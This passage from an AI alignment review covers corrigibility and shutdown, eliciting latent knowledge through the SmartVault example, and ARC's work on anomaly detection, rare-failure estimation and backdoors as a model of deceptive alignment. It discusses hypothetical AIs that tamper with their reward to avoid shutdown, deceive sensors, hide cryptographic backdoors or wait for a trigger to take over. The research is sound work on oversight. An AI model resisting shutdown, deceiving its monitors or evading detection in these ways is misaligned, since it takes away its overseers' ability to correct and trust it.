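Some researchers think occasional disobedience is acceptable. An AI that always obeyed would carry out people's mistakes, and the toddler in the car shows that obedience isn't always best. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate on whether this disobedience is desirable, citing Milli and colleagues, or a flaw, citing Carey. The answer depends on how much we trust the AI's model of people. An AI with a good model helps people when it overrides their mistaken orders, but disobedience prevents people from finding and fixing the errors in a bad model.

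Milli and colleagues also proposed detecting a bad model by having the AI obey every order for a fixed period and then check how well its model predicted those orders. In Carey's example, a faulty AI that expected people to request the risky action might notice that they often asked for the safe one. Carey replies that checking for some errors leaves the AI incorrigible with respect to all the others.

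A more radical reply is to make corrigibility a goal in its own right instead of deriving it from uncertainty about values. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) begins with a proof that maximizing a single ordinary reward isn't enough to make an agent corrigible. In the proof, an AI can either shut down, which earns 0 from then on, or tamper with its reward, which earns more than twice the normal maximum at every later step. An AI that maximizes expected reward therefore has no reason to shut down. The result follows almost directly from these payoffs, but it shows why the safety goals need protection from the task reward.

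Nayebi gives the AI five goals in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch available, tell the truth, avoid effects that can't be undone, and do the task. The AI may not sacrifice a higher goal for any gain on a lower one. For example, if the task gives a reward of at most 1 per step, and each step counts 1% less than the one before, the total reward from the task can't exceed 100. If each failure to defer carries a penalty of more than 100, no success at the task can make up for it.

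This ordering would solve the problem in the off-switch game. The AI with 95% confidence would wait for the person, even though it expects 8.5 from waiting instead of 9. The ordering would also help with Carey's example, because a sign error in the task reward couldn't override an order to shut down, and the second goal would count against a route that avoids the switch.

Nayebi proves that an optimal AI in a version of the off-switch game is corrigible however irrational the person is, provided the gaps between the priorities are large enough. A further theorem extends this to many steps and to new agents that the AI creates. It also covers AIs that learn or plan imperfectly, and its bound on their probability of failure grows linearly, not exponentially, with their errors. Nayebi proved elsewhere that the communication needed for alignment grows with the number of values, a difficulty that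 such a short list of goals avoids.

The theorems assume that the AI has these goals, and how to train a network to have them is still unsolved. An error in the task reward now matters less, but an error in the definition of deference could be as harmful as the sign error in Carey's example. Strict priorities also mean that the AI would take any action that raised the expected score on the top goal even slightly, no matter how much it harmed the lower goals. Nayebi reduces this danger by making the safety goals one-step tests. The AI passes the deference test by waiting for approval, so it has nothing to gain by gathering power to defer better later. For this to work in practice, the AI must care about passing the test now, not about how often it will pass in future.

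Checking whether a system has the right goals is also difficult. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide for every possibly hacked AI whether it will ever violate corrigibility. But efficient checks are possible over a limited number of steps, so people could repeat them regularly.

An AI that always defers to people would obey a shutdown request even from a toddler. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that a system should have to accept shutdown requests only in specified circumstances, so developers could exclude requests from small children or intruders. But the AI would have to recognise those circumstances correctly. If it wrongly classed its operators as intruders, it would resist them while believing that it was following the rule.

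## From eliciting a model's knowledge to aligning it

An AI that learns people's preferences from their behaviour needs a model of their mistakes, which it can't learn from behaviour alone. But an AI trained to predict many things about people may already know a lot about what they want. If developers could get it to report this knowledge honestly, they could use what it reports as another AI's goal. A solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would then solve part of alignment.

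### Two reporters that pass the same training

Christiano and colleagues explain ELK with the SmartVault, an imaginary building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. The AI that controls the building predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the footage would still look perfect. Extra cameras make this harder, but a capable enough AI might fool them all.

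The AI can predict the false picture only if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering. Developers could therefore add a reporter, a second output that draws on the same calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They would train it on scenes that people can label correctly, then rely on it in scenes that people can't judge.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the AI's picture of the world into human terms. For example, if the AI tracks what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond's position is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe. Both give the same answers in every scene that people understand. But if the planner finds a way to steal the diamond and fool the camera, the translator reports the theft,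 while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Training may even favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and get five wrong. The simulator can match all 1,000 labels, mistakes included, but the translator matches only 995. With perfect labels the two tie, and training could produce either.

ARC wants a training method that doesn't depend on luck, so it looks for one that survives every counterexample its researchers can think of. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible case in which that training would produce the wrong reporter. In one standard counterexample, the AI and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. No real model is structured this neatly, but a method with a worst-case guarantee must also work for models that are.

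### From knowledge of values to a goal

In an older statement of the alignment problem, a superintelligent AI would understand human values because it would have to predict people, but this understanding would be part of its model of the world rather than its goal. Reward learning would teach the AI the same values again, as a goal. Teaching it to predict is much easier, because developers only have to compare its predictions with what happened.

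This suggests that developers could elicit a predictor's knowledge of what people want, turn the answers into a utility function that scores every outcome, and train an agent to maximize that score. If all this worked, ELK would solve outer alignment.

The plan assumes that a good predictor of human behaviour represents human values. That may be wrong, because people may mostly follow habits and give inconsistent answers about what is good, or their values may depend on details of the brain that a predictor of behaviour never needs to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem strengthens this doubt, because if the same behaviour fits opposite preferences, an AI could predict it perfectly without representing the right ones.

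Even if a model's knowledge includes human values, they are hard to elicit. ELK research concentrates on narrow questions, such as whether anyone has tampered with a sensor or put tiny machines in someone's brain. People know what a true answer would mean, even if they can't find it themselves. The question of what people really want is vaguer and much broader. Honest answers to narrow questions might keep people safe for a while, but they don't by themselves provide a goal.

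Indirect normativity is a way to turn narrow answers into a goal. It defines what is good by a procedure for finding out, such as letting people live safely, learn and reflect, and then asking for their judgement. Christiano and colleagues think answers to even the narrowest questions may be enough to define an acceptable utility function in this way. ELK would then have to establish only that the people are safe and that nobody has interfered with them, and the people would settle the questions about values through their own reflection.

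Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, prefers a modest version in which the AI keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future judgement. The AI must then improve the world without influencing the judgement used to score it. Suppose a guesthouse manager's bonus depends on what the owner will think in five years. The manager could repair the damp building or persuade the owner that the damp doesn't matter. Whether that persuasion counts as interference is partly a question about values, so answering the narrow questions may also require answering questions about values.

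The last step has a separate problem, because a good reward doesn't guarantee a good agent. The CoinRun agents had the right reward and still ran past the coin. The utility function in this plan comes from the predictor's picture of the world, so it may keep working wherever the predictions do, but the agent trained on it could still pursue something else in new situations. Further training during deployment would correct some mistakes, but it wouldn't expose an agent that behaves perfectly until it can take over, because until then that agent would earn the same reward as a loyal one.

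Instead of training an agent, developers could search directly for plans with high scores, as the SmartVault does. But the search would find plans that exploit any errors in the utility function, which is Turner's objection to outer alignment. At best, then, the argument reduces outer alignment to ELK for questions about values, or to ELK for narrow questions plus a working form of indirect normativity.

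### Whether ELK is a separate problem

One critic argues that ELK reduces to either automating science or automating interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network do. Even if training were guaranteed to produce a translator and not a human simulator, the translator would still need a dictionary linking words such as "diamond" to parts of the AI's network. People correct only the translator's answers, so training may settle on any dictionary that makes their labels true. It might link "diamond" to the network's representation of eggs if that fits the labels. Fitting the labels is a weak test because, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, every consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation.

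Developers could respond by rewarding the reporter for accurate reports of what is in the vault. But the reporter would then have to investigate the world for itself, so the developers would be trying to automate science. The critic prefers to make the dictionary consistent with the network's structure, by training the reporter on experts' readings of the network and tracking each concept from the moment it forms.

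Some of an AI's concepts will have no human equivalent. In 1763, nobody knew that "jade" referred to two different minerals. If an AI at the time had foreseen that the jade in a vault would change from one mineral to the other, it could have truthfully reported that the jade was still there, even if the owners needed the original mineral. The critic wants the reporter to warn people when an answer leaves out a distinction they don't have.

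This argument identifies two routes to ELK but doesn't prove that they are the only ones. Still, ARC has also moved away from most of the training methods in its first report and towards explaining how networks work.

### ARC's map

ARC's 2024 map puts intent alignment at the top. Below it are ELK and alignment robustness, which means staying aligned in unfamiliar situations. Both depend on more technical problems, and at the bottom is the search for "heuristic explanations" of what networks do.

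| Solving this | Should help with | Because |
|---|---|---|
| ELK | Outer alignment | The reward can use facts that the model knows and people don't |
| ELK | Alignment robustness | People can check whether the model believes its actions are helpful |
| Low probability estimation | Alignment robustness | Developers can select or train models with a tiny estimated risk of catastrophe |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | ELK | It can flag reassuring reports that have an unusual cause |
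| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Alignment robustness | It can flag a model that stops behaving well for its usual reasons |
| Heuristic explanations | Low probability estimation and mechanistic anomaly detection | Both need an account of why the model behaves as it does |

The map's arrows mean only "should help" and don't show whether several solutions are all required or any one would be enough. The difference matters for alignment robustness, which has two technical routes that both depend on heuristic explanations. Suppose that, if researchers had heuristic explanations, each route would have an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works would then be 75%. But if heuristic explanations have only a 20% chance of succeeding, the overall chance is 15%, and adding more routes that depend on them could not raise it above 20%.

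### What a heuristic explanation is

Mathematicians often predict things they can't prove. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If a number being prime were independent of whether the number two higher is prime, about one number in 430 would begin a pair of twin primes, such as 11 and 13. The actual rate is closer to one in 325 because the two aren't independent. For instance, if a number is odd, so is the number two higher. Accounting for facts like this corrects the estimate without requiring a proof of it.

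A heuristic explanation of a neural network would similarly start with simple assumptions about which parts of the computation are independent, then add structure until it predicted the network's behaviour accurately. ARC thinks proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It also doesn't expect people to understand the explanations, which software would find and use automatically.

This approach depends on the no-coincidence principle, the idea that every surprising pattern in a computation has an explanation. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives the example of simulated billiard balls that keep ending up on one side of the table. Christiano argues that in essentially every case like this, people have eventually understood the pattern well enough to predict it by analysis. He thinks it very likely that the principle also holds for neural networks.

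The Hadamard conjecture is an awkward case for ARC. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The conjecture states that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four. Mathematicians widely expect this to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument for why and didn't find one. ARC has to expect either that the conjecture is false or that there is a simple explanation nobody has found yet.

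Christiano is less confident that explanations are practical to find. Gradient descent, which trains a network through many small adjustments, can produce behaviour far more complex than anything mathematicians have explained by hand. ARC needs a similar search that finds the explanation with a comparable amount of computation, and Christiano gives this less than even odds.

Some facts about a network have no explanation inside it. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text did. An explanation of the model can include this as a brute fact, but it can't treat "the model behaves well when asked" the same way, because a deceptive plan could be the real cause. A search for explanations can also explain too much. If a model had learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, the search might waste effort rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which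 the model had never learned.

ARC used to think it would have to decide which facts deserved an explanation. It now has a clearer but more ambitious aim, which is to explain everything that follows from the computation itself and accept only facts about the outside data as given. "The model behaves well" then wouldn't be accepted as given, because it is about as complicated as the model.

A reader of the 2024 map objected that no result justified putting heuristic explanations at its base. The reader compared the map with Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving physics from cellular automata, which are simple programs that update a grid. Someone who believes in that idea can draw a diagram with all of science resting on cellular automata, but the diagram isn't evidence that the idea is right.

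ARC replied that it was most committed to explanations being mathematical, rather than stories researchers tell about a network, because advanced models will use concepts people have no words for. It was less attached to independence assumptions, and said it should look for concrete cases to test its intuitions. ARC conceded that this didn't fully answer the objection. An argument for mathematical explanations in general is not evidence that ARC's particular kind will work.

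### Estimating the chance of a rare failure

Suppose an AI causes a catastrophe on one input in a million. Developers who test 10,000 random inputs have about a 1% chance of seeing it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) argues that such rare failures matter because they can become much more common when conditions change. For example, a deceptive model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

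ARC has tested estimation methods on a small version of this problem. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, take a language model M, a distribution D of input texts and a target token t, which is a word or piece of a word. The task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t],$$

the probability that the model's next token is t. Naive sampling draws inputs from D and counts how many produce it.

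*Low probability estimation in language models* describes two other families of methods. Importance sampling favours inputs that are likely to produce the target and then corrects for this, so an input sampled 1,000 times as often as it occurs in D counts for a thousandth as much. Activation extrapolation starts from the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the activity that would produce the target.

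The experiments used transformers with only one to four layers. According to ARC, the method inspired by heuristic explanations beat naive sampling but not the methods based on red-teaming, which search for inputs that cause the rare output. The result shows that a model's internals can provide information about events too rare to sample. But it gives no reason yet to prefer heuristic explanations to a good search for such inputs, even in very small models.

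ARC argues for continuing because some triggers are impossible to find by searching. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a cryptographic function turns its input into one particular 40-bit string. If the function is strong enough, finding such an input can be infeasible, but treating the function's output as random gives an estimate of about one in a trillion for the probability of misbehavior.

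In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC recommends three critical posts by David Matolcsi, one of its former researchers. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* describes a hypothetical AI that becomes dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary. Each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about eight prompts in a trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true rate depends on the prompts people write, so analysing the model can't determine it.

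ARC replies that its estimates only have to reflect what the model knows, because a model can't plan around a correlation it hasn't learned. But Matolcsi, after a year at ARC, still couldn't say what "knows" meant here. If it means the probability that a scheming model assigns to having a chance to strike, then extracting that number is an ELK problem. On this reading, low probability estimation depends on solving ELK, though it was supposed to offer a route to alignment robustness that avoided it.

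Developers could also use the estimates as a training signal without trusting them as real probabilities. An adversary would look for distributions of inputs with a high estimated risk, and training would bring it down. This would miss the model in an old example of Christiano's, which behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number too hard to factor with today's computers. A random string of 1,024 bits has roughly a one in 10³⁰⁸ chance of being one of the two factors. Even a perfect estimate would therefore be far too small to affect training, though the model might one day see the factors in the news. ARC accepts that catching such a model would take a more sophisticated method, which it doesn't yet have.

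### Detecting good results with a bad cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC proposed in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, approaches the diamond problem by checking whether the camera footage looks good for the usual reason. Developers collect many cases in which the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there, and find an explanation of why the footage looks good. If that explanation later fails to account for good footage, something unusual has produced it, such as a hacked camera. The method requires a set of cases with no successful tampering. It is narrower than ELK because it detects that something is unusual but not what the model believes.

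Existing detectors are unreliable. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on models' internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from the training environment. Some worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

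Harmless novelty is a problem even in theory. Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes a hypothetical robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, which the AI defeats with its own swarm. The diamond stays in place, but for a reason that didn't appear in the earlier cases. A detector sensitive enough to catch a new kind of tampering might also flag this defense, or even an unfamiliar drill.

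ARC's proposed solution uses the fact that half-finished tampering tends to look strange. If the AI hacks only one of two cameras, one shows the diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If it carries out only half of an honest defence, the diamond may disappear, but then both cameras will show an empty pedestal. Developers could therefore remove parts of a plan and see whether the predicted footage becomes inconsistent.

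Matolcsi calls this clever but lists several ways it could fail. A plan with 100 actions has about 10³⁰ subsets, which is too many to test, though an efficient search might be enough. An AI could hire people to do all the tampering, and removing the order to hire them would then leave no inconsistency. The method could also wrongly flag an honest AI that is protecting the cameras from a robber, because carrying out only half of its plan would leave some cameras unprotected and make the pictures inconsistent.

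Deceptive alignment raises a different difficulty, because a model might cooperate in training and attack in deployment for the same underlying reason, to gain power. If "the usual reason" is defined as seeking power, the attack doesn't count as an anomaly. A narrower definition would flag the attack but might bring back the false alarms.

ARC has also studied an easier problem called safe distillation, in which a fast, untrusted model learns to give the same answers as a slow, trusted one. An anomaly is a case where the two would disagree, and the detector has to flag it without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that even this is possible in the worst case. A fast chess network and a program that examines every line of play may choose the same moves, but their calculations may have no corresponding parts.

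### The plan in 2026

Winer describes a more specific plan in a 2026 account that doesn't represent the views of everyone at ARC. Developers would watch a model's training, record structure as it forms, and use the record to improve an estimate of the risk that the model causes a catastrophe. They would then train the model to make this estimate acceptably low. The plan has five ingredients: estimators that analyse a computation without relying on samples of its behaviour, a way to identify structure, a way to handle real-world data, a definition of good behaviour, and, optionally, mechanistic anomaly detection.

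The estimators are the most developed part. ARC's matching sampling principle holds that, for any type of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. "Mechanistic" has no exact definition, but the rough rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The rule is meant to protect against deception, since a model that passed 100 tests might fail the next one on purpose.

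Winer illustrates the rule with the Liouville function λ, which is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. For example, λ(10) is +1 because 10 is 2 × 5, and λ(12) is −1 because 12 is 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate

$$S = \frac{1}{2^{30}} \sum_{i=1}^{2^{30}} \lambda(i),$$

the average of λ over roughly the first billion numbers. Someone could sample 10,000 of them and take the average, which would typically be off by about 0.01. A mechanistic estimator assumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values are unrelated, so it starts at zero. Checking a number then moves the estimate by only about a billionth, because the result is evidence about that number and no other. If λ behaves like a series of coin tosses, the initial guess of zero is typically off by about 0.00003, so it is over 300 times as accurate as the sample before anyone has checked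 a number.

The guess would be bad if the assumptions were wrong. Winer noted that nobody had proved the independence assumption but that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis implies that the sum of the values grows about as slowly as it would for coin tosses, which is what the estimate needs, though it doesn't show that the individual values are independent.

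For multilayer perceptrons (a simple type of neural network) with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output over random inputs more efficiently than sampling. The algorithm summarizes the distribution of the inputs and works out how each layer changes the summary. ARC has launched a public contest to improve algorithms of this kind. But the dangerous networks will be trained, and training creates structure that the estimator must account for. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to do this, and Christiano says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks it is studying.

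The plan relies on watching training because the structure of a finished network might be too well hidden for anyone to find, a possibility that can be stated precisely using cryptography. A lab that only fine-tuned an old model would have no record of how most of the model's structure formed, so the lab might have to train a new one from scratch.

The rule against sampling needs an exception for real-world data, because some facts, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, can only be learned by observation. Winer considers this safe because nature, unlike a trained model, hasn't been optimized to look good to people. Combining samples with analysis can still give a more accurate estimate from the same number of samples. Suppose x follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 1, and we want to estimate the average of x² from T samples.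 Averaging the squares gives an expected squared error of 6/T. Estimating the mean first and calculating the answer from it gives about 4/T for large T. ARC has done little work on harder cases.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the map's main route to ELK, is now optional and mostly on hold. Winer writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and doubts that anyone at ARC can explain how it would work. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but ELK can't yet be reduced to mechanistic anomaly detection because nobody can state that problem precisely.

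Under the heading "Aligned to What?", Winer calls the definition of good behaviour the most neglected part of the agenda. The estimators need a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world, and ARC has recently spent very little time on where that function would come from. Obtaining this function is the step from knowledge to a utility function in the original argument for ELK, and it remains as open as it was then.

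Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. He considers the attempt worthwhile partly because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

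He also suggests that developers could manage without a full definition of good behaviour by asking the estimator how likely it is that an incident would look terrible if people investigated it. The estimate should jump when a model begins a takeover, even though the estimator has no concept of "trying to take over". This fails if the AI could also fool the investigators. Developers would then have to refer to what caused the evidence as well as the evidence itself, and the SmartVault was invented to illustrate this difficulty.

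## Using backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment

ARC can't yet state mechanistic anomaly detection precisely, so it can't prove that the method would catch a deceptive model. It has also studied a similar but precisely stated problem as a stand-in. This isn't a reduction, because solving the stand-in doesn't automatically solve the original problem. Researchers still have to check whether the two are alike in the ways that matter.

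ARC's stand-in is the detection of backdoors, which make a model misbehave on inputs with a secret trigger. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* matches the two problems as follows:

| Backdoors | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original model | Model that behaves well both in training and afterwards |
| Backdoored model | Deceptively aligned model |
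| Trigger | Input with clues that training is over, on which the model misbehaves |
| Attacker who inserts the backdoor | Training process |

### The game

The most direct defence against a backdoor is to inspect the model for one. But in 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that some models can have backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. If deception works the same way, developers may be unable to tell whether a finished model is deceptive.

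They might still be able to check each input as it arrives and step in if it is a trigger. An owner who can't tell whether a manager is a thief may still notice when the manager starts taking money from the till. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of detection into a game. The players use a fixed class of functions that answer yes or no, such as email filters that decide whether to block a message.

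1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which it is.

The defender sees the function's complete description and can draw more inputs from D. The backdoor is valid only if

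$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[f^*(x) \ne f(x)] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*),$$

so the two functions must agree almost everywhere but disagree on the trigger. The defender wins by accepting f or rejecting f*, and also wins if the attacker's f* is invalid. Guessing wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

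Defence is possible only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two filters that disagree about one email and use either as the original. Defence also requires the attacker to choose the original filter, f, before seeing the trigger, x*. Suppose each filter in the class blocks exactly one email. An attacker who chose f after seeing x* could let f be the filter that blocks x*, and let f* be one that blocks some other random email. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a filter that blocks one random email, together with another random email, and could only guess whether the filter was backdoored.

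### Defence with unlimited computing power

Without limits on computation, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. For example, filters that block every email above a certain length have a VC dimension of 1, because no such filter blocks an email but lets a longer one through.

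If the VC dimension is d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. Their proof puts it between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, unless these fall below one half. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes at most one answer in a million, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time.

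The winning method predicts the original function's output on the suspicious input. The defender labels a batch of random inputs using the suspect function, learns a new function from the batch, and evaluates the new function on the suspicious input. After repeating this with many batches, the defender takes a majority vote of the outputs and rejects if the vote differs from the suspect function's output. In the example, a batch of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one on which f and f* differ. Most batches are therefore unaffected by the backdoor, and a new function learned from one of these errs on at most 0.5% of inputs on average.

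The method can't do much better. If the class can label d inputs in every combination, the attacker can make D consist of those inputs and reverse the function's answer on the trigger without making the function look unusual. Once ε reaches 1/(d − 1), the defender can only guess.

The learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also describe a method that picks a random function close to the suspect function, instead of learning new ones from scratch, and compares the two functions' outputs. This works almost as well, and developers might be able to approximate it by slightly perturbing a network's weights.

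### Defence with limited computing power

A practical defence has to be efficient, meaning that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Any efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the efficient learner in the same voting method. This is a strict reduction of defence to learning. The conversion takes about 600 rounds of learning for 95% confidence, and it works only if the backdoor is rare enough that most batches don't include it.

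Learning doesn't reduce to defence in the same way. In a class of functions whose answers are all fixed by coin tosses, any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid f*, and the defender wins by always accepting. But no efficient algorithm can learn such a function.

The proof of this gives every program access to a shared source of random answers, which real computers don't have. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a class of ordinary, efficient programs could also be defendable but not learnable if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or a counterexample.

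Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, only one in 2ᵏ reaches a leaf at the end of k different tests. To change the answer on the trigger without changing it on many other inputs, the attacker needs a leaf that few inputs reach. The defender can therefore count the tests applied to an input and flag it as a possible trigger if there are many.

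Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in ten billion. The defender rejects any input that takes 17 or more questions to answer. In the original tree, each leaf that deep receives less than one input in 100,000, and there are at most 1,000 of them, so a random input reaches one at most 1% of the time. If the trigger reaches a shallower leaf in the original tree, it must reach a leaf at least 17 questions deep in the backdoored tree, so the defender rejects it.

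This defence runs the tree once and draws no samples. Christiano and colleagues call it "mechanistic" because it is based on how the function reached its answer. Such defences are harder to find for more complicated functions. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input. Every component of the formula regularly receives every possible pattern of signals, so looking for unusual signals wouldn't reveal the trigger, but rewriting the formula in a simpler form would.

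### What obfuscation rules out

Boolean circuits, which combine simple logical operations, are about as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove that circuits of polynomial size are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to construct such obfuscation under well-studied cryptographic assumptions.

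The proof uses a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, and compares three obfuscated programs. The first computes the function normally. The second gives the same answers, but stores its answer to the trigger separately and contains only a reduced key that reveals nothing about that answer. Obfuscation makes these two programs indistinguishable to an efficient observer. The third, the backdoored program, is the same as the second but with the stored answer reversed. An efficient observer can't detect the reversal, because without the full key either answer looks equally likely. The first and third programs are therefore indistinguishable too, and an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

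The obstacle is entirely computational. The two programs disagree on only one of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs, so a defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every time when n is large. An efficient defender who had the full key would also win, by calculating the correct answer to the trigger.

### Which results carry over to deception

The attacker in the game may be weaker than training because it can't choose the trigger, whereas a deceptive model would misbehave when its own reasoning indicated that it could succeed. The attacker may also be stronger, because it can choose any function in the class, including one scrambled by cryptography, while training makes many small adjustments to improve a score. A proof that defence is possible therefore applies to deceptive alignment only if training can't do anything the attacker couldn't, and a proof that defence is impossible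 applies only if training could produce something like the function in the proof.

The voting method looks promising at first. A network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, and ARC assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to that number. Training would remove any difference between a deceptive model and an aligned one that appeared on more than a tiny fraction of training inputs, so the remaining difference is probably small enough for the theorem to apply.

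But the vote works by learning new models from batches that probably miss the random trigger. A new model might become deceptive for the same reasons as the first, and a committee of deceptive models would not help expose another. ARC concludes that the method seems to be "exploiting the flaw in our analogy". ARC has a similar worry about other methods that look for a more normal version of the suspect model, because deception may come from general-purpose reasoning that those methods favour.

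A deceptive model might also have many triggers, for example if it misbehaves whenever it sees convincing evidence that training is over. The theorem allows f* to differ from f on several inputs, but its confidence is an average over random triggers. If the defender misses 1% of triggers, a model that chooses when to misbehave might use only that 1%.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) gives some evidence that the gap between unlimited and efficient defenders doesn't depend on random triggers. It studies a related game in which the attacker chooses the inputs but has less control over the function. Defence is again possible for every task with bounded VC dimension, but cryptography rules it out in some cases when computation is limited.

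Mechanistic defences may carry over better to deceptive alignment because they don't rely on training another model. If a deceptive model has an internal process for recognising that training is over, that process should be active on triggers and inactive on most training inputs. A defence that detected this process could work regardless of how the model acquired it. But the clearest example of a mechanistic defence so far is counting questions in a decision tree.

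Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the exact circuit in the obfuscation proof. ARC argues that a trained network could still be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers struggle to understand what networks do. This is much weaker evidence than the theorem, because people's difficulty in reading a network doesn't show that every efficient program would fail too.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a case where the obfuscation barrier doesn't arise. Suppose the hidden rule that determines the triggers can affect a model only through the labels on its training examples. If the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, then training has learned the rule, and a defender with the same number of representative labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure.

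Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the backdoored models classified new inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both stayed at chance, about 50%. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

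This makes cryptographic hiding look less likely when a rule has to be learned from data. But developers facing a deceptive model wouldn't have labelled examples of its triggers, and the model's plans might come from its own reasoning rather than from labels. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows that no method for cleaning a model without finding its triggers can beat learning a new model from scratch on every possible distribution of inputs, so such a method needs assumptions about the distribution.

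### Why ARC wants to watch training

The obfuscation theorem concerns a defender who has only the finished circuit and samples of its inputs. Developers can also record how a model was trained. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) suggests studying the training data and watching the model during training to see when the backdoor appears. The hope is that this record would help developers the way the secret key would help the defender in the proof.

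By 2026 this was part of ARC's main plan, because in the worst case obfuscated weights would make it hopeless to analyse a finished network. Whatever the model learned during training would also go into ARC's estimator of the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a model discovers that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, and people don't know this. An estimator without that fact might rate a plan to mass-produce the chemical as safe, while one that learned it alongside the model could predict the damage. Winer thinks it would be infeasible to extract every such fact from the finished model, but probably possible to extract them during training.

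The Alignment Research Center's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes why this might be feasible if training searches for the model and its explanation in parallel. If each small change to the model required only an equally small change to the explanation, the explanation would never grow larger than the model. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes a similar target, in which a structured network with a trillion parameters would have an explanation of about the same size. Neither proves that explanations can be kept to this size during training.

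The theorem shows that inspecting finished weights can't provide a worst-case guarantee for all circuits, but inspection might still work on the networks that developers train in practice. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it may miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic models by focusing on the worst case.

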